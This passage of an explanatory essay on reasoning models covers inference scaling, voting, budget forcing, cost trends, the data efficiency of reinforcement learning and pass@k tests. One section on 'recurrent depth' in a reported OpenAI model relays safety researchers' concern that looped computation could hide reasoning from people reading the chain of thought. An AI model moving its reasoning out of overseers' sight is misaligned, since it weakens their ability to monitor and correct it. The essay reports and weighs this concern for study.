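The figure of 10,000 assumes that the training curve is exactly half as steep as the inference curve. A rise from 33% to 66%, taken literally, implies a factor closer to 4,000. No score can pass 100%, so neither line can stay straight for long, and Ord treats both as the middle of an S-shaped curve. He finds about the same inference slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. On other benchmarks the gains are smaller or stop below 80%.

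By this reading, ten times as much reinforcement learning improves scores about as much as three times as much inference. Ord checks the ratio against o3, OpenAI's next large reasoning model, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same scores. The extra training can be worth the money for a company with many users, since it pays for the training once and saves on every answer.

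Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, agrees that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve. But it warns against relying on the factor of 10,000, because that figure rests on slopes read from a few data points, and outsiders don't know the details of the training behind those points.

### One long chain or many attempts

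A model can use extra inference compute to write a longer chain of thought, or to attempt the same problem many times. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem. The score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and to 93%, or 13.9 problems out of 15, when it used a learned scoring function to pick the best of 1,000 attempts.

These gains take a lot of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 5 points with voting and about 6 with re-ranking, compared with 30 points in the steep part of the inference curve. The comparison somewhat understates the benefit of repeated attempts, because o1 already solved three quarters of the problems and had less left to gain.

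Voting works when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 40% of its attempts and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%. A vote among 64 attempts will then almost always be right. But if the correct answer appears in 30% of attempts and one wrong answer in 50%, the vote will usually be wrong, and adding attempts makes a wrong result more likely. On GPQA Diamond, voting among 64 attempts raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and its score in biology fell slightly.

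A scoring function can choose a correct answer that only a few attempts reached, provided it can recognise one. OpenAI found the same in programming, with a version of o1 that it had trained further for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points when OpenAI selected the most promising programs and would have averaged 156 with a random selection. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 without any selection, above the gold medal threshold, because the contest's own tests identified the programs that worked.

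Repeated attempts can run at the same time, so the user waits no longer than for a single attempt, but they cannot build on one another. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it writes something down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes precise the argument that a long enough sequence of dependent steps has to pass through the written chain of thought. Sixty-four separate chains of 1,000 tokens therefore can't replace one chain of 64,000 tokens when each step needs the result of the one before.

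Repeated attempts alone can help a model little. Voting among 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's AIME score from 9.3% to 13.4%, far below o1's score from a single attempt.

### How much of the gain comes from length

A reasoning model may do better than its predecessor because training improved its thinking, or because it writes much more. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI tried to separate these effects in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025).

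One way to measure the gain from reasoning is to estimate how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to get the same benchmark score. The estimate uses an S-shaped curve, fitted to a family of models, that relates pretraining compute to scores. The compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score is divided by the compute of the model that the reasoning model was probably built from. By this measure, o1's advantage over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond was worth about nine times the pretraining compute, although the reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training cost.

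To separate the gain from training from the gain from inference, Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of MATH and a mock AIME. They credited the improvement with thinking off to training and the further improvement with thinking on to inference. The two gains were about equal, and together they were again worth roughly a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, with estimates ranging from 1 to 100 times. Because the gains multiply, an even split would make each worth a factor of about 3.2.

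This depends on a guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Anthropic hasn't confirmed that, but it described the newer model with thinking switched off as an upgraded version of the older one. If Anthropic also improved the model in other ways, some of the gain credited to reasoning training came from those changes.

Even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain credited to training came from longer output. Turning thinking on multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20. Ho and Berg acknowledge that the extra length with thinking off also makes their even split uncertain.

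Ord reanalysed the same data, with the same guess about the base model, to correct for this. He plotted each score against the average number of tokens written, on a logarithmic axis, and drew a line through the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The line estimates what the newer model would score if it wrote as few tokens as the older one. He attributed the difference between that estimate and the older model's score to training, and any further gain along the line to inference.

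| | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer output (points) | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest chains were about 30 times as long as the older model's answers. The estimated share of the mock AIME gain that came from longer output is probably too high, because a straight line fits badly near the ends of the scale. But Ord reports that with S-shaped curves, most of the gain still comes from longer output. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from a better base model than he assumed, reasoning training would have contributed even less.

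Ord writes that reasoning training is what allowed the model to make productive use of such long chains, so his results don't show that the training achieves little. His method measures the benefit of training at the older model's length, where a model has little room to reason. One could just as well measure it at the longest length, by making Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 30 times as much and comparing the two models there. Training would deserve credit for all 34 points on MATH if the older model gained nothing from the extra tokens, but for only 6 if it gained 28. Neither analysis includes this comparison, so the answer has to come from experiments on other models.

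### Making a model write more

The most direct experiment is called budget forcing. When the model is about to end its chain of thought, the program blocks the token that would end it and inserts the word "Wait", which makes the model continue. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that this raised the scores of s1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. But its developers had first trained it on examples of reasoning, so it had already learned how to use the extra tokens.

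Other models benefit less, or not at all. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) found that forcing made answers longer and less accurate. The model re-derived parts of the problem that it had already settled and then reached a wrong answer. The paper also found that a model trained by reinforcement learning on chains of up to 24,000 tokens stopped improving at about that length. *Budget Internalization* (2026) studied models trained with a fixed limit on length. The training improved their accuracy within the limit, but afterwards inserting "Wait" made them spend more tokens without the usual rise in scores.

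*SkillFactory* (2025) compared three ways of training a model. Each version wrote up to 4,096 tokens and was then prompted to continue. On Countdown, a number puzzle, being prompted to continue raised scores by 1.2 points for the version trained only by reinforcement learning, 4.7 for a version distilled from R1, and 5.3 for one that had first practised checking and retrying on its own output. On multiplication, the version trained only by reinforcement learning gained 6.9 points, while the one that had practised retrying gained only 1.3, probably because that version already retried without being prompted. Some of the improvement came from interrupting models that were repeating the same passage, not from deeper thinking.

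Researchers have also given base models more compute without asking for longer chains of thought. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes a program that repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and favours versions to which the base model gives a high probability. The aim is to sample each answer with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the probability that the base model gives to the whole answer. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The paper reports single-attempt scores similar to, and sometimes better than, those of a leading reinforcement learning method, with no additional training.

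A later test was less favourable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the method with the original settings to three base models. It raised their scores on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, by 2.4 to 3.5 points, but models trained by reinforcement learning scored another 8 to 12 points higher. On the 2025 AIME, the method raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 9.6% to 13.8%. Choosing the most probable token at every step, which needs no extra compute, gave 13.3%.

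On balance, these results support the view that training makes longer chains of thought useful. A model needs practice in checking its work and changing course before more tokens help it much, and it may need that practice on chains of the same length. Most of the forcing experiments used models that already had some reasoning training, so it is less certain how a raw pretrained model would perform. A developer that wants the full gain has to pay for both the training and the long chains, regardless of which contributes more.

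### Why the split matters for the pace of progress

Ord estimates that the first reasoning models added about 1% to the cost of training. Their best results needed about 30 times as much inference compute. The leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so a thirtyfold increase per answer is a serious expense. A developer can repeat such an increase only a few times before an answer costs more than it is worth. If most progress came from longer output, it would slow down at that point, but progress from better training could continue without making each answer more expensive.

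Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a rising cost per task can be harmless, because people also take longer over bigger tasks. If a model completes a task twice as long and uses twice as many tokens, its cost relative to human labour hasn't changed, and developers could repeat that kind of progress indefinitely. They couldn't indefinitely repeat progress that relies on spending a rising share of the human cost. The essay illustrates this with invented data and offers only a suspicion that most progress in 2025 was sustainable. It names gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a likely exception.

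Another analysis by Redwood Research found that, on tasks so long that the leading models succeed only half the time, inference costs roughly 3% of what a person would cost. This share has not increased as the models have improved. There is therefore room to spend more per task, at least on the software-heavy tasks that such measurements use.

### What a fixed level of performance costs

The price of a given result also falls after a model first achieves it. Epoch AI's reply to Ord gives an example from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about 3. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of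 about five over a full year.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected current and past prices for running benchmarks and found a similar trend. For the leading models, the price of a given score in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. Some of that fall came from cheaper hardware and competition. To isolate the effect of better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at openly available models, where competition keeps prices close to costs, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left an improvement of about 3 times per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a more exact estimate by the same group, 3.2 times per year on GPQA Diamond, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

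Some published figures are far higher. An earlier Epoch AI study found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI calls that study poor evidence for this purpose, because it did not account for reasoning models and was unusually vulnerable to models trained to do well on the benchmarks.

Developers bring the price down by distilling the reasoning of a large model into a smaller one and by training models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Better software and newer chips also make each token cheaper. The price may not keep falling at the same rate, since a model can probably become too small for general work however well its developer distils it. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice, so the measured savings may be too large.

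If prices fall by 5 to 10 times a year, a result that first costs 30 times as much as an ordinary answer will fall to the ordinary price in about one and a half to two years. If only better methods lowered prices, by 3 times a year, it would take about three years. The extra cost of long chains is therefore temporary for any given level of performance, but users who always want the best model will keep paying more. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the leading models was rising by 3 to 18 times per year, because the models were getting larger and reasoning for longer. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects that a chip shortage would raise the price of the strongest models, while most users would turn to smaller ones that soon catch up.

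### More computation for each token

In September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that the company had changed how the model uses inference compute. The technique is called recurrent depth, and a model that uses it is called a looped transformer. After a token passes through the model's layers, the model sends the result back through some of them before it writes anything.

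Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, uses Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, to explain looping. The model has 22 layers and uses each one twice, so every token passes through a layer 44 times. It takes up much less memory than a model with 44 different layers but needs about as much computation per token. In one research model with 3.5 billion parameters, whoever runs the model can choose the number of loops. Extra loops kept improving its results on mathematical word problems and programming, while its scores on a test of everyday common sense levelled off after about eight loops. Looping is another form of inference scaling, and it can give a model more steps in sequence without a longer chain of thought.

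How far OpenAI has gone with this is only partly known. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, has said publicly that the depth of computation in its current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka considers looping highly likely but notes that the statement would also fit a model with more layers and no looping. In Fortune's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning readable. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, published in October, also treats looping as fact. OpenAI has promised more details of the architecture.

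The safety researchers Kahn interviewed worry that developers will move more and more reasoning into loops that nobody can read. Pachocki's limit suggests that the effect is modest for now. At a given layer size, doubling the depth roughly doubles the computation per token, whereas extended thinking multiplied Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output by 10 to 20. Astra needs fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reach the same accuracy, but that doesn't prove it uses hidden reasoning. Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, needs about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and Raschka attributes such differences mainly to stronger models making fewer mistakes that they have to correct.

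## What it means to learn from less data

OpenAI called o1's training "highly data-efficient" but gave no figures, so the claim depends on what counts as data. In pretraining, data means text, measured in tokens. In reinforcement learning, it could mean the different problems in the training set, the solutions people wrote for the model to imitate, the tokens the model writes in its own attempts, or the information in the scores. People may also call a method efficient just because it needs little compute.

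These amounts can differ enormously within one training run. DeepSeek published enough about R1-Zero to work out a rough upper limit for each:

| | R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | Pretraining of its base model |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct problems | 333,000 | none set as such |
| Solutions written by people | none | whatever the web text contained |
| Tokens | 210 billion, all written by the model | 14.8 trillion |
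| Information in the scores or targets | 5.3 million bits | about 44 trillion bits |
| Compute | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The run drew 512 problems in each of 650 rounds and may have drawn some more than once. The token count assumes that all 5.3 million attempts reached the length limit, although most were much shorter. The compute estimate uses this token count, with two FLOP per active parameter to generate each token and six to train on it. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit, while pretraining provides about three bits per token.

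### One problem instead of thousands

Training on a single problem can greatly improve a model's mathematics scores. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model that Alibaba had pretrained for mathematics. They filled each batch with 128 copies of one problem, and the model made eight attempts at each copy, or 1,024 attempts per step. With the best problem they found, the model's score rose from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500 and from 17.6% to 35.7% on average across six mathematics benchmarks. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave 73.6% on MATH-500 and a six-benchmark average of 35.9%.

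To choose candidates, they first trained on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps and ranked them by how much the model's success rate on each one varied. Selecting the problems therefore required the full dataset, even though the later training did not. But the choice of problem mattered less than this selection process suggests. They report results for 14 problems, each used alone, and 12 of these raised the MATH-500 score by at least 28 points. The other two were a problem with a wrong reference answer, which still raised the score by 18 points, and one so hard that the model almost never earned a reward, which raised it by 9.

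If a model improves without being rewarded, much of the improvement probably has little to do with solving the problem. Wang and colleagues investigated this with another of their successful problems, which asks what wind speed would produce a certain pressure on a sail. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, though the dataset gives the answer as 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts.

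| Treatment | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0 |
| No training, but the wind problem and the model's own solution placed in the prompt | 59.0 |
| Reward for the wrong answer 4 | 57.0 |
| Reward for a huge number that the model never wrote | 64.4 |
| Reward for any final answer in a readable format, right or wrong | 65.4 |
| Reward for the answer 12.8 | 72.8 |

(The scores for the two wrong answers are the best from any point in training. On that basis, rewarding 12.8 gives 74.8%.)

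Rewarding the format alone produced about 29 of the 37 points. Before training, the model put a final answer where the marking program could find it in only 60% of its responses to MATH-500, and about 40% trailed off into repetition. Wang and colleagues also had a second model look for the correct answer anywhere in each response, and it found hardly any more than the marking program had. So the training taught the model to reach an answer, not just where to put it. The remaining 7 points depended on rewarding the right answer.

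The full set of 1,209 problems also owed most of its effect to format. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the format on that set, the model reached 65.0%. One problem could match 1,209 partly because most of the available gain came from a habit that any problem could teach. On other models, the wind problem usually fell further short of the full set:

| Starting model | Average before training (%) | One problem | 1,209 problems |
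|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general model | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 |

The last row is the most relevant, because that model had already learned to write long chains of thought by imitating R1. Trained on one problem, it gained 6.9 points but began to get worse after about 100 steps. Four problems brought the average to 46.8%, and sixteen brought it to 47.9%. The other 1,193 problems added only 1.2 points. More problems help, but the benefit of each additional problem falls quickly, at least for small models and short runs.

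*LIMR* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning on 1,389 problems selected from a set of 8,523 worked at least as well as training on the full set. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single mathematics problem improved a model's results in physics, chemistry and biology. Training on a synthetic problem designed to combine several subjects worked better than training on any natural problem or on larger datasets.

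The Qwen models are an easy case, however. Alibaba pretrained them on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to measure what reinforcement learning adds. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, used a Llama model for some experiments for this reason. Later results with random rewards added to the doubts about Qwen. Raising a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 36% on school competition problems also doesn't show how many training examples it takes to improve a model that already solves nearly all of those problems.

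### Solutions to imitate

Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward needs only a final answer, so it can work without written solutions, as in R1-Zero's training. Two studies from early 2025 each fine-tuned a model on a small set of long worked solutions. They are often cited as further proof that reasoning takes little data, but neither used reinforcement learning.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a model on 817 problems with carefully chosen solutions. The model scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH, while earlier models fine-tuned on about a hundred times as many solutions had scored 6.5% and 59.2%. The model also outscored them by 40.5 points across ten benchmarks, which included kinds of problem that were not in its training set.

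Ye and colleagues selected the 817 problems from tens of millions. They first removed every problem that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. They then ran stronger reasoning models, including R1, on the rest and kept only the problems that these models often failed to solve. Making this small dataset therefore took a vast collection of problems, a good deal of compute, and models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

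*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced s1-32B, the model used in the original budget-forcing experiment. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions, which took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. People wrote the questions, but the chains of thought came from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, so this was distillation.

| | Training examples | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
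|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1-32B with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| 32B model distilled from R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,029 questions and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Fine-tuning on all 59,029 brought no substantial gain over fine-tuning on the 1,000. Selecting 1,000 at random, or only for length or only for variety, made the AIME score about 30% worse on average. Correctness seems to have mattered less than expected, since their grading model graded only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions as correct. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted the fine-tuned model to learn the process of reasoning.

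The last row of the table shows the possible benefit of the other 799,000 examples. The model distilled from R1 scored 16 points higher on AIME than s1-32B did with budget forcing, and Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could close that gap. R1 may also have been a better teacher than Gemini. In a later version, s1.1, the team replaced Gemini's chains of thought with R1's, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recounts, and the share judged correct rose to 63.0%.

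*Continually self-improving AI* takes the s1 result to mean that the ability to reason is already latent in the pretrained model. Ye and colleagues interpret their own result in much the same way. Both experiments fit that interpretation and are strong evidence that a model can learn to reason at length from a few examples. They are weaker evidence about how much data the whole process needs, because that total includes the data used to train the models that wrote or selected the examples.

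### Tokens that the model writes for itself

Wang and colleagues trained their model on one problem, about the wind and a sail, but the model attempted it 1.9 million times over 1,860 steps. With a limit of 3,072 tokens per attempt, it could have written up to 5.9 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning needs fewer problems because it can reuse them, and each attempt produces new text for the model to learn from.

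Epoch AI estimates that R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during its reinforcement learning, using 6 × 10²³ FLOP of compute. That compute would have cost around $1 million, about 20% of the cost of pretraining. The token and compute figures are consistent, since 8 FLOP × 37 billion active parameters × 2 trillion tokens is 5.9 × 10²³. Measured in tokens, the reinforcement learning would have used a large amount of data, though only about a seventh as much as the base model's pretraining.

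Epoch AI stresses that the estimate is uncertain, and it looks too high compared with DeepSeek's account. R1-Zero cannot have generated more than about 0.21 trillion tokens. R1 had separate reinforcement learning stages, but these would have had to generate nearly ten times R1-Zero's maximum to reach 2 trillion. A few hundred billion tokens or fewer seems more likely, which would put the compute closer to 2% of pretraining compute than to 20%.

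Some models have needed much less. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which went through 90 steps of reinforcement learning, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts at each. At roughly 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is about 460 million tokens and less than 0.01% of the compute used for pretraining. Reinforcement learning for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took about 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of its pretraining compute. But both models had first been trained to imitate the output of another developer's reasoning model, o3-mini in Microsoft's case and R1 in Nvidia's. Their own reinforcement learning could be short because those earlier models had already been through a longer process.

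Whether these tokens should count as data depends on what is scarce. If the worry is that human text will run out, they shouldn't count, because nobody had to write them and the model can always produce more. In that respect, reinforcement learning gets around the limit on pretraining. But it needs more computing power per token, about eight FLOP per parameter compared with six in pretraining, and it uses the hardware less efficiently. A model can read existing text many tokens at a time, but it has to write one token after another, and the chips are idle for much of that time while data arrives from memory. Epoch AI adds that the final training run may use a small part of the total computing power if developers have to run many experiments to find which problems and rewards work.

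### At most one bit per attempt

Toby Ord is much more critical in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He compares how much a model can learn from each token in the two kinds of training.

An event that has probability p carries −log₂(p) bits of information, so a surprise carries more than something expected. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the average information in a pass-or-fail score is

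H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

When p is 0.5, this is 1 bit, the maximum. Suppose that 1 attempt in 100 succeeds. A success then carries 6.64 bits but is rare, so it contributes 0.066 to the average. A failure is so predictable that it carries only 0.0145 bits, and it contributes 0.014. The total is about 0.08 bits. The total is the same when 99 attempts in 100 succeed, and Ord notes that turning a fairly reliable model into a very reliable one could therefore take a lot of compute.

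An attempt may run to 10,000 tokens, so one bit per attempt is 0.0001 bits per token, and 0.08 bits per attempt is 0.000008. In pretraining, every token comes with a target. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and also using the context reduces it to about 3 (a loss of 2 corresponds to 2.9 bits). Pretraining therefore provides about 30,000 times as much information per token as reinforcement learning at its best, and nearly 400,000 times as much when only 1 attempt in 100 succeeds.

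Longer tasks make the ratio worse. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task in its tests. Ord guesses that about a million of these were output. Training on such tasks would give a model less than one bit of information per million tokens it wrote, or about a millionth of what pretraining offers. Overall, he estimates the loss of information at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

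The score is the only new information the model gets from each attempt, so it receives no more than one bit, even though the attempt changes billions of parameters. The direction of the change comes from the model's own text, which it could have written without any training.

Thinking Machines tested a consequence of this argument. If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a model should be able to store what it learns in very few parameters. The study used a method called LoRA, which leaves each of the model's weight matrices W as it is and trains a small addition to it:

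W′ = W + γBA

The factor γ is a constant, and B and A are thin matrices. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A is a single row, so the update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, this gives about 3 million trainable parameters in total.

The researchers trained this model by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 MATH problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the scores contained at most 320,000 bits, which should fit easily into 3 million parameters. Rank-1 LoRA did as well as training every parameter. Larger runs with Qwen3-8B-Base on harder problems gave a similar result, and the models trained with LoRA also learned to check their work and backtrack. In supervised fine-tuning on large datasets, however, small LoRA additions ran out of capacity and learned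 more slowly. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce even R1-Zero's training, whose 5.3 million scores contained at most one bit each, or about two thirds of a megabyte in total.

The same arithmetic helps explain why imitation works with so few examples. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts. A correct solution from elsewhere gives it 6.64 bits, the information in one success, while reinforcement learning would need about 82 attempts, on average, to provide as much. The solution also shows the model what to write at every step.

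### What a bit is worth

Reinforcement learning plainly works, although this calculation suggests it hardly should. Ord gives several reasons for caution about his own argument. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may learn less than that in either kind of training. Developers can also give partial credit, and a score with many possible values could carry more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Most importantly, information differs in value. It is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded, but seldom useful to know the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum.

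*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, uses that last point to reply. Most of the information in pretraining serves the wrong objective, because nobody needs a model to predict every word of the web. The model learns to solve problems only as a by-product. Reinforcement learning provides far fewer bits, but all of them concern whether the model did the task. The essay describes most of the adjustments in pretraining as noise for any one task, and this noise can obscure the small part that matters.

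In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on one particular problem raised the model's MATH-500 score by 28 points in 20 steps. Those steps took 20,480 attempts and therefore provided at most 20,480 bits of information, about as much as two pages of plain text. Most of the gain probably came from format, which is why so little information was enough. The model could already write finished answers and only needed to do so more consistently.

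In their longer runs, scores seem even less closely tied to the number of bits. The model was solving its one training problem almost every time before step 100, and after that the rewards carried almost no new information. But its benchmark average rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 when it trained on the wind problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 when it trained on a geometry problem. By the end, its attempts at the training problem mixed the correct calculation with multilingual gibberish, though it still answered other problems normally. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the late gain to an extra term in the training objective that encourages more varied output. Without that term, the model improved little after step 150.

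The essay also argues, less convincingly, that the number of bits cannot be what matters. It says that fine-tuning a model on its own correct attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning gives the model a target at every token. The essay provides no measurements to support this. More importantly, the model wrote those tokens itself, so their wording teaches it nothing new about the problem. The only new information is that the attempt passed. Both methods therefore provide at most one bit per attempt, and fine-tuning also leaves out the failures.

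Ord and the essay both expect reinforcement learning to produce deep but narrow improvement. Ord thinks it has succeeded because developers chose to train on mathematics and programming, which are also what the prominent benchmarks test. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, from Ming dynasty politics to fashion advice, so a better score in one area used to go with improvement in many others. He expects this link to weaken as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. The essay likewise attributes the uneven abilities of current models to a reward that covers only some tasks.

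The bit count is therefore a poor guide to how much a benchmark score can rise. It better indicates how much the training can add that the model lacked, which is little. If a few thousand bits are enough to bring out a skill, the model must have had most of that skill already. Pass-or-fail scores would be a very slow way to teach a model a large body of new facts or methods.

### The same training without pretraining

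If R1-Zero's training were applied to a network with random parameters, the network would pick each token more or less evenly from its whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a correct answer requires just five particular tokens in a row, including the tags that mark where the answer begins and ends, the chance of writing them at any given place is 1 in 100,000⁵, or 1 in 10²⁵. Even if the network wrote 210 billion tokens, R1-Zero's maximum, the chance of a single correct answer in the run would be about 1 in 50 trillion, and without any rewards the parameters would never change.

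Pretraining raises the success rate to a level where the scores carry information. R1-Zero's base model solved 15.6% of AIME problems before the first round of reinforcement learning, and at that rate a score carries about 0.6 bits on average. The saving in data therefore depends on the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining that came first. In LIMO, Ye and colleagues argue that a few hundred examples are enough only if the model already has the relevant knowledge, and they point out that pretraining now includes much more mathematics. By their count, Llama 3 was trained on 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, twice as many as Llama 2 was trained on in total.

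Reinforcement learning from scratch does work in some settings. Before language models became dominant, researchers used it to train programs to play Go and Atari video games. A game offers only a small choice of moves at each turn, so even random play sometimes earns a reward. Those programs still needed enormous amounts of practice, and what they learned did not carry over to other tasks. Ord mentions an agent that was superhuman at Go but could not have played noughts and crosses.

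People are sometimes held up as the standard for learning from little data. A person can pick up a simple Atari game within minutes, while a program that starts from nothing needs far more play. The 2026 essay attributes this difference to what the person already knows. Someone who can already see, move and pursue a goal has only a small adjustment to make, much like a pretrained model starting reinforcement learning. On this view, the person's few minutes of play should be compared only with the model's reinforcement learning, and everything the person learned beforehand with its pretraining.

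Because reinforcement learning depends on earlier training, some of the data it saves has to be supplied before it begins, in another form. Ordinary web text contains few examples of someone working through a long task with software tools, so a base model seldom succeeds at such tasks and reinforcement learning has few successes to reward. According to the essay, developers therefore add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns by next-token prediction from text that resembles the behaviour they want. They switch to rewards only once the model succeeds reasonably often.

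## Whether the training teaches new abilities or brings out existing ones

According to the elicitation hypothesis, reinforcement learning adds no abilities and only makes a model more likely to produce correct solutions that its base model already produces occasionally. The opposing hypothesis is that the training can teach a model to solve problems its base model could not, as it did for programs that play Go.

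How far reinforcement learning can improve a model depends on which hypothesis is right. If the training only brings out existing abilities, a reasoning model can at best solve on its first attempt the problems its base model could solve in many attempts. Once it reaches that limit, further reinforcement learning would not help, and developers would need a better base model. If the training teaches new abilities, each gain can make harder problems solvable, and the base model sets no fixed limit.

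### The pass@k test

Researchers try to tell the hypotheses apart by giving both models many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each problem in a set 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves half the problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest.

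| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45 |
| 16 | 15 | 50 |
| 69 | 50 | 50 |
| 256 | 92 | 50 |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model does 45 times better than the base model. But the training has also made it unable to solve half of the problems, and with 70 or more attempts per problem the base model does better.

In practice, researchers draw a large number n of attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes at least one of them:

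pass@k = 1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k)

Here choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. If 3 of 1,024 attempts are correct, pass@256 is about 58%.

With many attempts, guessing becomes a problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. On a test with four options per question, 16 random guesses have a 99% chance.

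### Base models that catch up

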